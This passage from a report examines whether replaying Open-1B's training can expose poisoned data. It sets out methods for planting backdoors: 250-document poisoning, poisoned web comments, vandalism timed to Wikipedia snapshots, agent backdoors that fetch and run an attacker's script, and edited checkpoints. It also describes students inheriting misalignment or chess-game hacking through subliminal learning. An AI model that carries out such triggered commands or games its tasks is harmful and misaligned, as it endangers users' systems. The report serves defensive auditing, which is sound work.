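Gensyn's other products suggest that auditors may not be able to read all of the RepOps source code. Its Reproducible Execution Environment uses RepOps to run finished models, though not to train them. According to Gensyn's documentation, the scripts are open source but the package as a whole is not, and the proprietary parts come from the company's servers. According to its licence notes, the developer kit's source is open, while the compiler and the reproducible operations come as binaries. If the Open-1B audit program uses RepOps in the same form, an auditor can read the instructions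 for a replay but can't read the code that does the multiplications.

A dishonest arithmetic library could work like Thompson's compiler, recognising the Open-1B run and producing results that match the published hashes. There is no sign that RepOps does this, but a match obtained with the developer's own binary is weaker evidence than one obtained with independent software. Wheeler's remedy would work quite well here. A second team could write its own routines from a complete description of the rounding rules and the order of every sum, then replay some steps with them. If the results agreed, a trick in RepOps would be much less likely.

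One open alternative is RepDL, a Microsoft library with public source code that also gives identical results on different hardware (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025). It performs operations in a fixed order and uses correct rounding, which means always returning the representable number closest to the exact answer. An auditor could use RepDL for a new training run, but it would probably not reproduce Open-1B's hashes without changes, because two libraries that are each consistent can still give different results if they fix the order or the rounding differently.

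Auditors also need the version of RepOps that produced Open-1B's hashes, so somebody has to preserve it. According to Gensyn's documentation, version 0.6.0 of the execution environment changed the exact output of one routine, so the current version may fail to confirm some earlier results.

### What a complete match would rule out

If auditors replay every step with software they trust and everything matches, they can rule out training on an undisclosed document. They can also rule out that a different model was swapped in partway through, because the state after the swap would not follow from the state before it.

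The final hash lets users detect changes made after training. Someone can alter a few of a finished model's weights and pass it on under the original name. A demonstration of such tampering in July 2026 cost less than $100. An altered copy of Open-1B would not match the final hash, but each user has to check their own download, because an audit of Gensyn's original doesn't cover altered copies from other sites. The check also stops working once someone converts the weights to a smaller number format, as people often do to run a model on a laptop.

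Even a perfect match leaves some room for manipulation. The seed, 42, is a very common choice, so it is unlikely that Gensyn searched through many seeds for a convenient one. But unlike the seed that Choi and colleagues recommend, it does not depend on the corpus. A developer who uses a seed like 42 can work out in advance when the model will read each document, and adjust the corpus before publishing it.

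### What the auditor learns about the text

Open-1B's corpus combines four public datasets, which together hold about 450 billion tokens. The run used 89% of each.

| Dataset | Content | Documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 240.0 million | 66.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 59.5 million | 13.3% |
| The Stack v2 | Program code | 27.4 million | 12.0% |
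| Proof-Pile-2 | Science and mathematics | 5.3 million | 8.0% |

Donaghy and colleagues mostly relied on the filtering the datasets' publishers had already done, and added three filters of their own. They kept only FineWeb-Edu pages that scored at least 3 for educational value, kept only code files with permissive licences and a size of at most one megabyte, and removed empty documents. None of these three filters checks for malicious text. The publishers' filters remove duplicates and select for good writing, so a well-written page designed to mislead a model could easily pass them, and a few hundred such pages can be enough to plant a backdoor.

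Malka's remedy applies to Gensyn's copy of these datasets. An auditor should download the four originals from their publishers, apply the three filters and compare the results with Gensyn's copy. The filters are simple, so this is one of the easier parts of the audit.

Donaghy and colleagues claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". On a weak reading, this means that whatever the model learned from text, it learned from these 332 million documents. That is true, but it rules out very little. A collection of web pages this large contains many errors and some support for almost any opinion, so almost any bias "may be present". An auditor who spent one minute on each document would need more than 600 years to read them all, and would still have to predict how training combined them.

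Replaying the training run does not show an auditor which biases the model has. The paper's introduction says that some biases in models with downloadable weights are "difficult, if not impossible, to detect" until someone analyses the particular subject they concern, and this is just as true of Open-1B. A replay does not test the model's answers about elections or medicines. An auditor who suspected a political slant would have to test those answers, as researchers do with any other model. The published record would then help the auditor find the cause, because they could search the corpus and replay the relevant steps.

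The paper does not report tests of this kind. Its benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning. The released model is a base model, meaning it has only been pretrained, and few people would use it in that state. Anyone who turns it into an assistant will add post-training, which Gensyn's hashes do not cover.

Post-training may also be harder to replay. In some of it, the model writes its own answers or uses outside tools, then learns from the results. According to Gensyn's documentation, a run involving outside tools is reproducible only if the application records exactly what each tool returned and supplies it again. To make an assistant as replayable as Open-1B, a developer would have to save every web page and program output the model received during training and publish them with the corpus.

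## Poisoned web pages: 250 documents in a pretraining corpus

About 80% of Open-1B's training text comes from web pages. An auditor can confirm that the run used those pages without knowing who wrote them or why. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining text assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption because they train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 190,000 documents of the average length in Open-1B's corpus.

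Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. In their tests, 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens, and a model less than a twentieth of its size needed about as many.

### Training 72 poisoned models

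Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing power. In separate runs, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

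The backdoor made a model write gibberish after it read the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could test for it during pretraining. A trigger that makes a model obey harmful requests is harder to study, because a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse them.

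The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the *perplexity* of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training.

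| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In each run, the backdoor also took hold after the model had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the diluting effect of their extra clean text because they can learn from fewer examples.

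### Switching to German

Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so the team tried a second backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its developers had published saved training states, which let the team resume the original run partway through and add poison. In the poisoned samples, a trigger of three Latin words preceded a passage that switched from English to German. The attack success rate was the share of triggered outputs that switched language.

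The team varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, the attack had similar success rates whatever the share. The model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch, possibly because each batch updates the weights only once and the model needs several updates to learn the behaviour. When every sample in a batch was poisoned, the backdoor worked well after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 samples, whether this happened a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through or near the end. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one attack with thinly spread poison, and other attacks can need many more documents.

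The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. The team continued for at least 1,700 steps. Every version started with a success rate near 100%, but the rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had spread the poison. They had only three versions to compare and drew no general rule. In a separate run, the success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

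Clean training helps an attacker in another way, because it would make a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident. Just after the poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but this soon became rare as the model trained on more clean text.

### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. They also did not test their backdoors against realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since planted a backdoor during pretraining that survives such post-training.

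The amount of training text matters too. The models trained from scratch used about 10 to 40 tokens per weight, while Open-1B used about 248. These experiments don't show whether 250 documents would plant a backdoor in Open-1B. The number of documents needed might stay constant at that ratio, or training on so much clean text might gradually remove the backdoor.

The team also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in from outside, past any filters the developer uses.

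### How outsiders get text into a corpus

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed study of this problem, described two attacks on publicly downloadable datasets. The first exploited image datasets that publishers released as lists of web addresses, leaving users to download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses were on domains whose registrations had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, and everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would have received the attacker's pictures.

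The second attack targeted Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots instead of the live site, and the snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then. Editors might soon undo the change, but the snapshot would keep it permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nobody blocked the attacker's accounts.

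Hashes stop only the first attack. If the publisher lists a hash for every picture, a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this after the team warned their publishers. The check also rejects harmless changes, since many owners resize or re-encode their pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Checking the hash of a Wikipedia snapshot only confirms that the downloader has the same copy as everyone else, including any vandalism. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until editors have had time to correct it.

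They had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies the text for both of Open-1B's web datasets. There is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who reviews changes, and a legitimate page may change by any amount between visits.

Since then, researchers have found that an attacker doesn't need to own a website or time an edit. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comment sections under ordinary web pages. They took about 182,000 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies, and ran the copies through the public software that prepares text for the OLMo 3 models. They then multiplied three probabilities:

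- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived when the software extracted plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for spam, language and quality.

The result is 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the OLMo 3 corpus. An attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most of those have nowhere to comment, so by the same figures about 6,300 comments would be enough if the attacker posted only on suitable pages that the crawler visits. Automated tools can easily post that many. Graf and colleagues didn't post on real sites, and some sites would block such tools, so an attacker would probably need more pages and comments than these figures suggest.

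This estimate can't be combined directly with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, because neither study shows that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish.

Graf and colleagues showed that text written like comments can shift a model's preferences. They trained models on claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these claims made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, up from 52.5%, though post-training removed most of the shift. The claims came to about half a million tokens, or very roughly 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many into the corpus.

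The same study found that online advertisements are a poor way to poison text, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

### Looking for 250 pages among 332 million

Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned pages in a corpus of 332.2 million documents, the size of Open-1B's. An auditor who reads n documents at random from a corpus of N has roughly this chance of meeting at least one poisoned page:

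1 − (1 − n/N)²⁵⁰

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 4 million. Reading that many documents at one minute each would take seven and a half years without a break, or 33 years of ordinary working hours. A minute is optimistic, since the average document has 1,356 tokens, or around 1,000 words.

The auditor must also recognise a poisoned page when reading it. Anyone would notice 500 random tokens, but a page that praises one aircraft maker looks like millions of ordinary pages. If the auditor recognises one poisoned page in ten, the number of pages to read rises to about 40 million. If the auditor recognises only one in a hundred, even reading the whole corpus gives a 92% chance of finding any.

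After finding one poisoned page, the auditor would still have to find most of the others to clean the corpus, although the first could make them much easier to find by revealing the trigger.

### What filters and searches can do

Auditors don't have to read pages at random, because software can examine all 332 million documents. Even an imperfect filter can be useful. If it removes 90% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus has to get 2,500 into the unfiltered data. If it removes 99%, the attacker needs 25,000. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison because an attack requires so little. That is true against an attacker who can post without limit, but a weaker filter could still stop someone with only a few hundred pages.

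Ordinary quality filters would probably remove many of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it catches a page that an attacker posts many times. It works less well when the copies differ. The gibberish documents had different openings and different random tokens, and a poisoned comment sits on a page full of other text. In the comment study, removing duplicate documents did not change how much poison survived. Donaghy and colleagues did not remove duplicates between Open-1B's datasets. The two web datasets overlap, so a poisoned page that passed both sets of filters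 could be in the corpus twice.

Filters designed to find poison have had mixed results:

- *Fine-tuning examples.* *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. They had to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, and most versions found none. The poisoned examples read like normal, relevant answers. Poison made up about 2% of that dataset, so it was far more concentrated than 250 pages in a web corpus.
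- *Images with captions.* *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results. Poisoned examples have to push a model in the same direction to have an effect, so the TraceGuard filter looks for patterns that they share. It suppressed attacks in 19 different set-ups and kept more of the clean data than some rival filters. It also removed harmless examples from clean datasets, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to avoid it.

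The TraceGuard approach seems more promising for web text, because an attacker can make each page look normal but still needs all of them to train the model to do the same thing. But its results come from a different kind of data and don't show how well it would find 250 pages among hundreds of millions.

False alarms matter more to an auditor than to a developer. A developer can discard 1% of the corpus without much loss, but an auditor has to work out which of the flagged documents are poisoned, if any. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents produces a list of 3.3 million documents, at most 250 of which are poisoned.

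Publishing the corpus helps here because anyone can search it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for exact strings of text and used it to index 46 terabytes. The index includes all of DCLM-Baseline, which supplies two-thirds of Open-1B's tokens. The engine can count how often a short phrase occurs in under half a second, then retrieve the documents that contain it. Xu and colleagues also searched web text for questions from well-known AI tests, and found up to 40% of one test's questions.

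That search worked because they already had the questions. An auditor who learns that a certain odd phrase makes a model misbehave could find every page containing it in minutes, but without a suspect phrase, the auditor doesn't know what to search for. The trigger may also be ordinary. One trigger Hu and colleagues tested was any file path containing a particular company's name, and a search for the name would return mostly harmless pages.

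Openness also helps the attacker, because the developers of several open corpora publish their sources and filtering software. An attacker can run a poisoned page through the same filters and revise it until it passes. Graf and colleagues point out this risk but say nobody has yet measured how much this access helps attackers. A secret filter would be harder to evade, but outsiders could not check how the developer had chosen the text.

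### Replaying a poisoned step

Exactly reproducing a training run also reproduces the effect of the poisoned pages. When an auditor replays a step that contains one of the 250 pages, the step strengthens the backdoor slightly, just as it did in the original run, and the result still matches the published hash.

If the auditor deletes a poisoned page before the replay, the replay fails. The weights change slightly differently without the page, and because the software joins documents end to end, the text after it shifts into different windows, so the hashes of the remaining steps don't match either. An auditor therefore can't remove the poison and still confirm the run, and a developer who wants a model that was never trained on those pages has to train a new one, with new hashes.

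## A backdoor that survives clean later training

Removing poisoned pages from a corpus requires training a new model. Hu and colleagues tested whether clean post-training could instead remove a backdoor from the existing one. They studied *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and poisoned only the pretraining corpus. In their largest model, the backdoor worked far more often after post-training than before it.

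The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main experiments and less in others. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training:

1. It learned to imitate about 144,000 sample answers, many of them terminal commands.
2. It trained on about 9,400 pairs of answers, learning to prefer the safer answer in each pair.
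3. It attempted 200 command-line tasks and learned from software that checked the results.

The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one week and delete them the next.

### Stating a rule instead of giving examples

An attacker can teach this behaviour by *demonstration*, writing fake chat transcripts in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. But a filter can look for chat-transcript markers, and the attacker does not know which chat format the developer will use. Hu and colleagues wrote their transcripts in 32 public formats, none of which matched the one used in their own post-training.

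They also tried *declaration*, in which a document states the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. For example, a changelog or a note between engineers might mention that a certain kind of folder needs a certain set-up step. Another language model wrote these documents on 10,000 technical topics and in 50 styles, so they had little in common except the link.

Declaration worked much better than demonstration. In the best case for each design, declaration succeeded on 92.7% of requests and demonstration on 3.2%, counting a success if any of 32 samples contained the harmful command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but does not correct a false belief that the model can use in a new format. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

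The experiments used two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to plant it in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company would type such paths themselves, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the poisoning. In the 4-billion-weight model, paths that never appeared in the poisoned data set off the backdoor as often as paths that did, which shows that the model had learned the general pattern.

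### How often the backdoor worked

Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 responses to each. The table shows the results for declaration poison after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs. The single-sample rate is the share of all responses that contained the harmful command.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 samples | Ordinary trigger, single sample | Rare trigger, any of 32 samples | Rare trigger, single sample |
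|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes sense from the attacker's point of view, because an agent with many users will encounter the trigger many times and one success may be enough. The lower figures are more appropriate for estimating the risk from a single request.

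The two measures together also show that the successes cluster on certain requests. In one run of the largest model with the rare trigger, 3.96% of responses contained the command. If every request had carried the same risk, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 73% of requests, but they did so on only 20%. A tester who suspects a backdoor should therefore try many different requests instead of repeating a few.

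With both triggers, the backdoor succeeded more often in larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Three small models are weak evidence for that. Success rates also varied widely between runs with identical settings, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the ordinary trigger, and commercial developers do much more post-training than Hu and colleagues did.

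The large gap between the triggers may partly be due to the requests they appeared in. The rare trigger appeared in routine jobs such as searching logs, and the team excluded requests to download or install anything. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where running a script from the internet is less out of place.

Without the trigger, the backdoor almost never appeared. The post-trained agents produced the harmful command in 0.0% of responses to 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the team removed the rare trigger from its own test requests, the rate was at most 0.06% of samples. Models with no poison in their corpus never produced the command. The paper reports no such control for the ordinary trigger, such as the same set-up requests with a different company's name, so it is less clear how much that backdoor depends on the name.

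### Fewer poisoned documents

The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured for web comments, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments to get that many into a corpus. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested smaller amounts, using the rare trigger and the largest model.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success in any of 32 samples | Single-sample success |
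|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Each row is a single run, and the first is the most successful of the three runs at that level, so the drop looks steeper than it would if the row showed their average. A rate of 1.4% is low, but the same requests without the trigger gave 0%. Getting 2,500 documents into the corpus would take only about 63,000 comments.

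In the earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough to make a model write gibberish, but here they had no measurable effect at any model size. It is probably harder to teach a model to run a specific command in response to a trigger and still do so after extensive retraining. For this kind of backdoor, it is unclear whether the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8% on a corpus of 40 billion tokens, while the larger model reached only 0.8% on 100 billion. But these were single runs, and results vary too much between runs to settle the question.

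### Good scores and a partial replay

Ordinary capability tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% across five benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, and got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. A government agency that picked a model by its scores would have no reason to avoid the poisoned one. If the developer had also published the corpus and recipe, every hash would match in a rerun, and the agency would have a reproducible, capable model that ran an attacker's script when the trigger appeared in its input.

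A replay of post-training alone gives even less assurance. Developers often build an assistant on a base model that somebody else released, and the replay starts from that same base model. If an auditor reads all the examples that Hu and colleagues used, finds nothing wrong, replays the three stages and gets a perfect match, the auditor has shown that clean training turned the base model into the assistant. The auditor has learned nothing about whether the base model already had a backdoor.

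Testing the base model first might not help either. Before post-training, the largest model with the rare trigger produced the harmful command on only 0.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. With the ordinary trigger, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 85% across three runs, then averaged 92% after the first stage of post-training. A base model hasn't learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests, so tests can miss a backdoor that is already present. An investigator who compared results from before and after this stage could easily blame the clean examples for a backdoor that came from the web pages.

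### Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints

Attackers can also interfere directly with post-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of such attacks on coding agents, discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints. Bitwise reproduction helps much more against poisoned checkpoints than against poisoned datasets.

A replay trains on a poisoned dataset again, just as it does on poisoned web pages. A poisoned checkpoint is one that the attacker has already trained and offers for download, usually with a harmless description. If that description names a clean dataset and a recipe, anyone who reruns the described training will get different weights.

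In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built checkpoints of this kind from two open-weight models. They first trained the models on records of coding tasks, some of which contained a trigger and a harmful action. They included copies of these records without either, so that the models would learn to act only on the trigger. This made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the team then trained them on clean tasks until their performance recovered. The backdoor survived, with success rates of up to 96.2%, and could work in several coding programs. Some of the poisoned models scored higher than the clean originals on standard tests, which would encourage people to download them.

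The attack almost never succeeded unless the team also trained the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. A user who read that reasoning could therefore see that something was wrong, even when the agent's final reply mentioned only the task the user had requested.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training, by editing a model's weights directly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes one such method, called Lazarus. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units, is enough. A hash check exposes the edited file if the attacker distributes it under the original model's name. If the attacker presents it as an improved version, a different hash is expected, and only a replay of the claimed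 improvement would show that the weights did not come from it.

However, an attacker who releases a poisoned checkpoint can omit the training data, as many honest publishers do, so that nobody can replay the training. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor. A rule that accepted only reproducible checkpoints would force an attacker to publish the poisoned examples too. The hashes would match despite the backdoor, but other people could look for the poisoned examples in the published data.

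### Scanning the finished model

A scanner that finds backdoors in the weights would help in both situations, because it would need neither the corpus nor the recipe. Microsoft's scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned training data. It gets the suspect model to produce text, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how strongly each one changes the model's output and internal attention. This does not require prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. As summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always gave the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models tested with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies.

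These are good results, but a clean scan is far from a guarantee. If the scanner misses 5 of 41 backdoors, a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor of that kind by a factor of about eight. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The method seems weaker when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

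Poison from pretraining may be even harder to recover this way. If the text a model generates freely matched its corpus exactly, poison would make up one token in a thousand at Hu and colleagues' highest poisoning level and one in 200,000 at their lowest. Models do not reproduce their corpora that evenly, and post-training changes what they write, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. Hu and colleagues do not report scanning their models.

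Other researchers look inside the network:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The method ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors it was tested on, in two small models. But Khilar also found ways to defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty that helped to hide the trigger, some parts of the network still ranked it first, but the overall ranking did not.
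- *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion weights. The researchers already knew the trigger, so this helps to study a backdoor more than to discover one.
- *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes simple classifiers that watch a model's internal activity and recognise when a backdoor is about to act, even without examples of the trigger. They did this very accurately in controlled tests. They could warn a user during an attack, but they do not certify a model in advance.

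Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can spot the unusual edits that Lazarus leaves in the weights. But those edits are concentrated in a few neurons, and a backdoor introduced by training may be spread much more widely.

Scanning would be more useful on a model with a published corpus, because an auditor could search the corpus for any suspect phrase the scanner found and read the rule that the attacker wrote into the matching documents. Without the corpus, the auditor would have only a suspicious string, which might be an accident of training.

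In this case, the auditor might find the poison without a scan. Hu and colleagues argue that their declarations leave filters little to detect, because the documents are ordinary prose and the trigger can be an ordinary name. But every poisoned document has to teach the model the same command, including the address of the attacker's server. An auditor could list every address that appears in the corpus in instructions to download and run a script, and investigate any unfamiliar one that appears in thousands of documents. An attacker could divide the poison among several addresses, but the model would then have fewer documents from which to learn each one.

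Such a search would not find a backdoor that makes an agent write subtly insecure code, because such code needs no fixed address or command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant this kind of backdoor as durably through pretraining. For fixed commands, they recommend giving agents few permissions and checking risky commands before running them. Those checks might not catch insecure code either, because the user asked the agent to write code.

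## Synthetic data that carries a teacher model's traits

An auditor who searches a corpus for an attacker's web address or trigger phrase can miss poison in *synthetic data*, which is training data written by another model, because the poison may not be visible in the text. The *teacher* model writes the data, and the *student* model trains on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers.

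### Number lists from a teacher that loves owls

In the main experiment, the teacher was an ordinary chat model whose *system prompt*, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation, told it that it loved owls. The researchers asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt, and asked it in many different ways to name its favourite animal. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

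Code and worked solutions to maths problems also passed on traits. Cloud and colleagues could not find these traits in the data. A language model judge failed to detect them, and so did models given hundreds or thousands of the examples in their prompts.

The team also used a *misaligned* teacher, trained to behave harmfully across many subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026), a news report on the study, takes its title from one student's advice.

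### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Its main idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Suppose both models start from the same weights, θ₀, and one small training step gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights to θ₀ + εd. Here d is the direction of the change and ε is a small number. For some input x, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The two models' outputs on x then differ by about εJd. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce this difference, its weights move by about

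ηε JᵀJd

To find out whether this brings the student closer to the teacher's trait, take the product of the student's movement with d:

d · (ηε JᵀJd) = ηε ‖Jd‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever x is about. It stays where it is only if the two models already give the same output on x.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The two models' outputs then differ mostly because of everything else that separates them, and the student's J is different too. But the theorem does not show that transfer between different models is impossible. It also covers only a small step in which the student trains on the teacher's full outputs, whereas most students train for thousands of steps on sampled text.

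### Paraphrases, skills and backdoors

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose because lists of numbers are unusual training data. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference for an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then trained a new copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, compared with a student whose teacher had no special preference. The increases for wolves and elephants were less than three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

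The team then made the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, including a sentence that called them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so training on text about dolphins does not by itself explain the result. A check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases, though no human checked them systematically. A filter for text in favour of dolphins would be useless here.

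More complicated traits can pass to a student too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained on number lists that contained no names or French, then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names. A third student, whose teacher cheated at computer chess, tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

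Along with the text, the backdoor and chess students received the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens at each point, with their probabilities. A published corpus normally contains only the text, which gives a student much less information. Dubiński and colleagues passed on the French backdoor through text alone, but they needed 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000.

### What carries the trait

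Researchers disagree about how the transfer works. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute most of it to a *steering vector*, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in one direction. They found that the animal-loving prompt shifted the teacher's activity in much the same direction as training shifted the student's. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the teacher's preference. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. Neither steering nor training on number lists could make their Qwen model favour frogs, giraffes, rabbits or raccoons.

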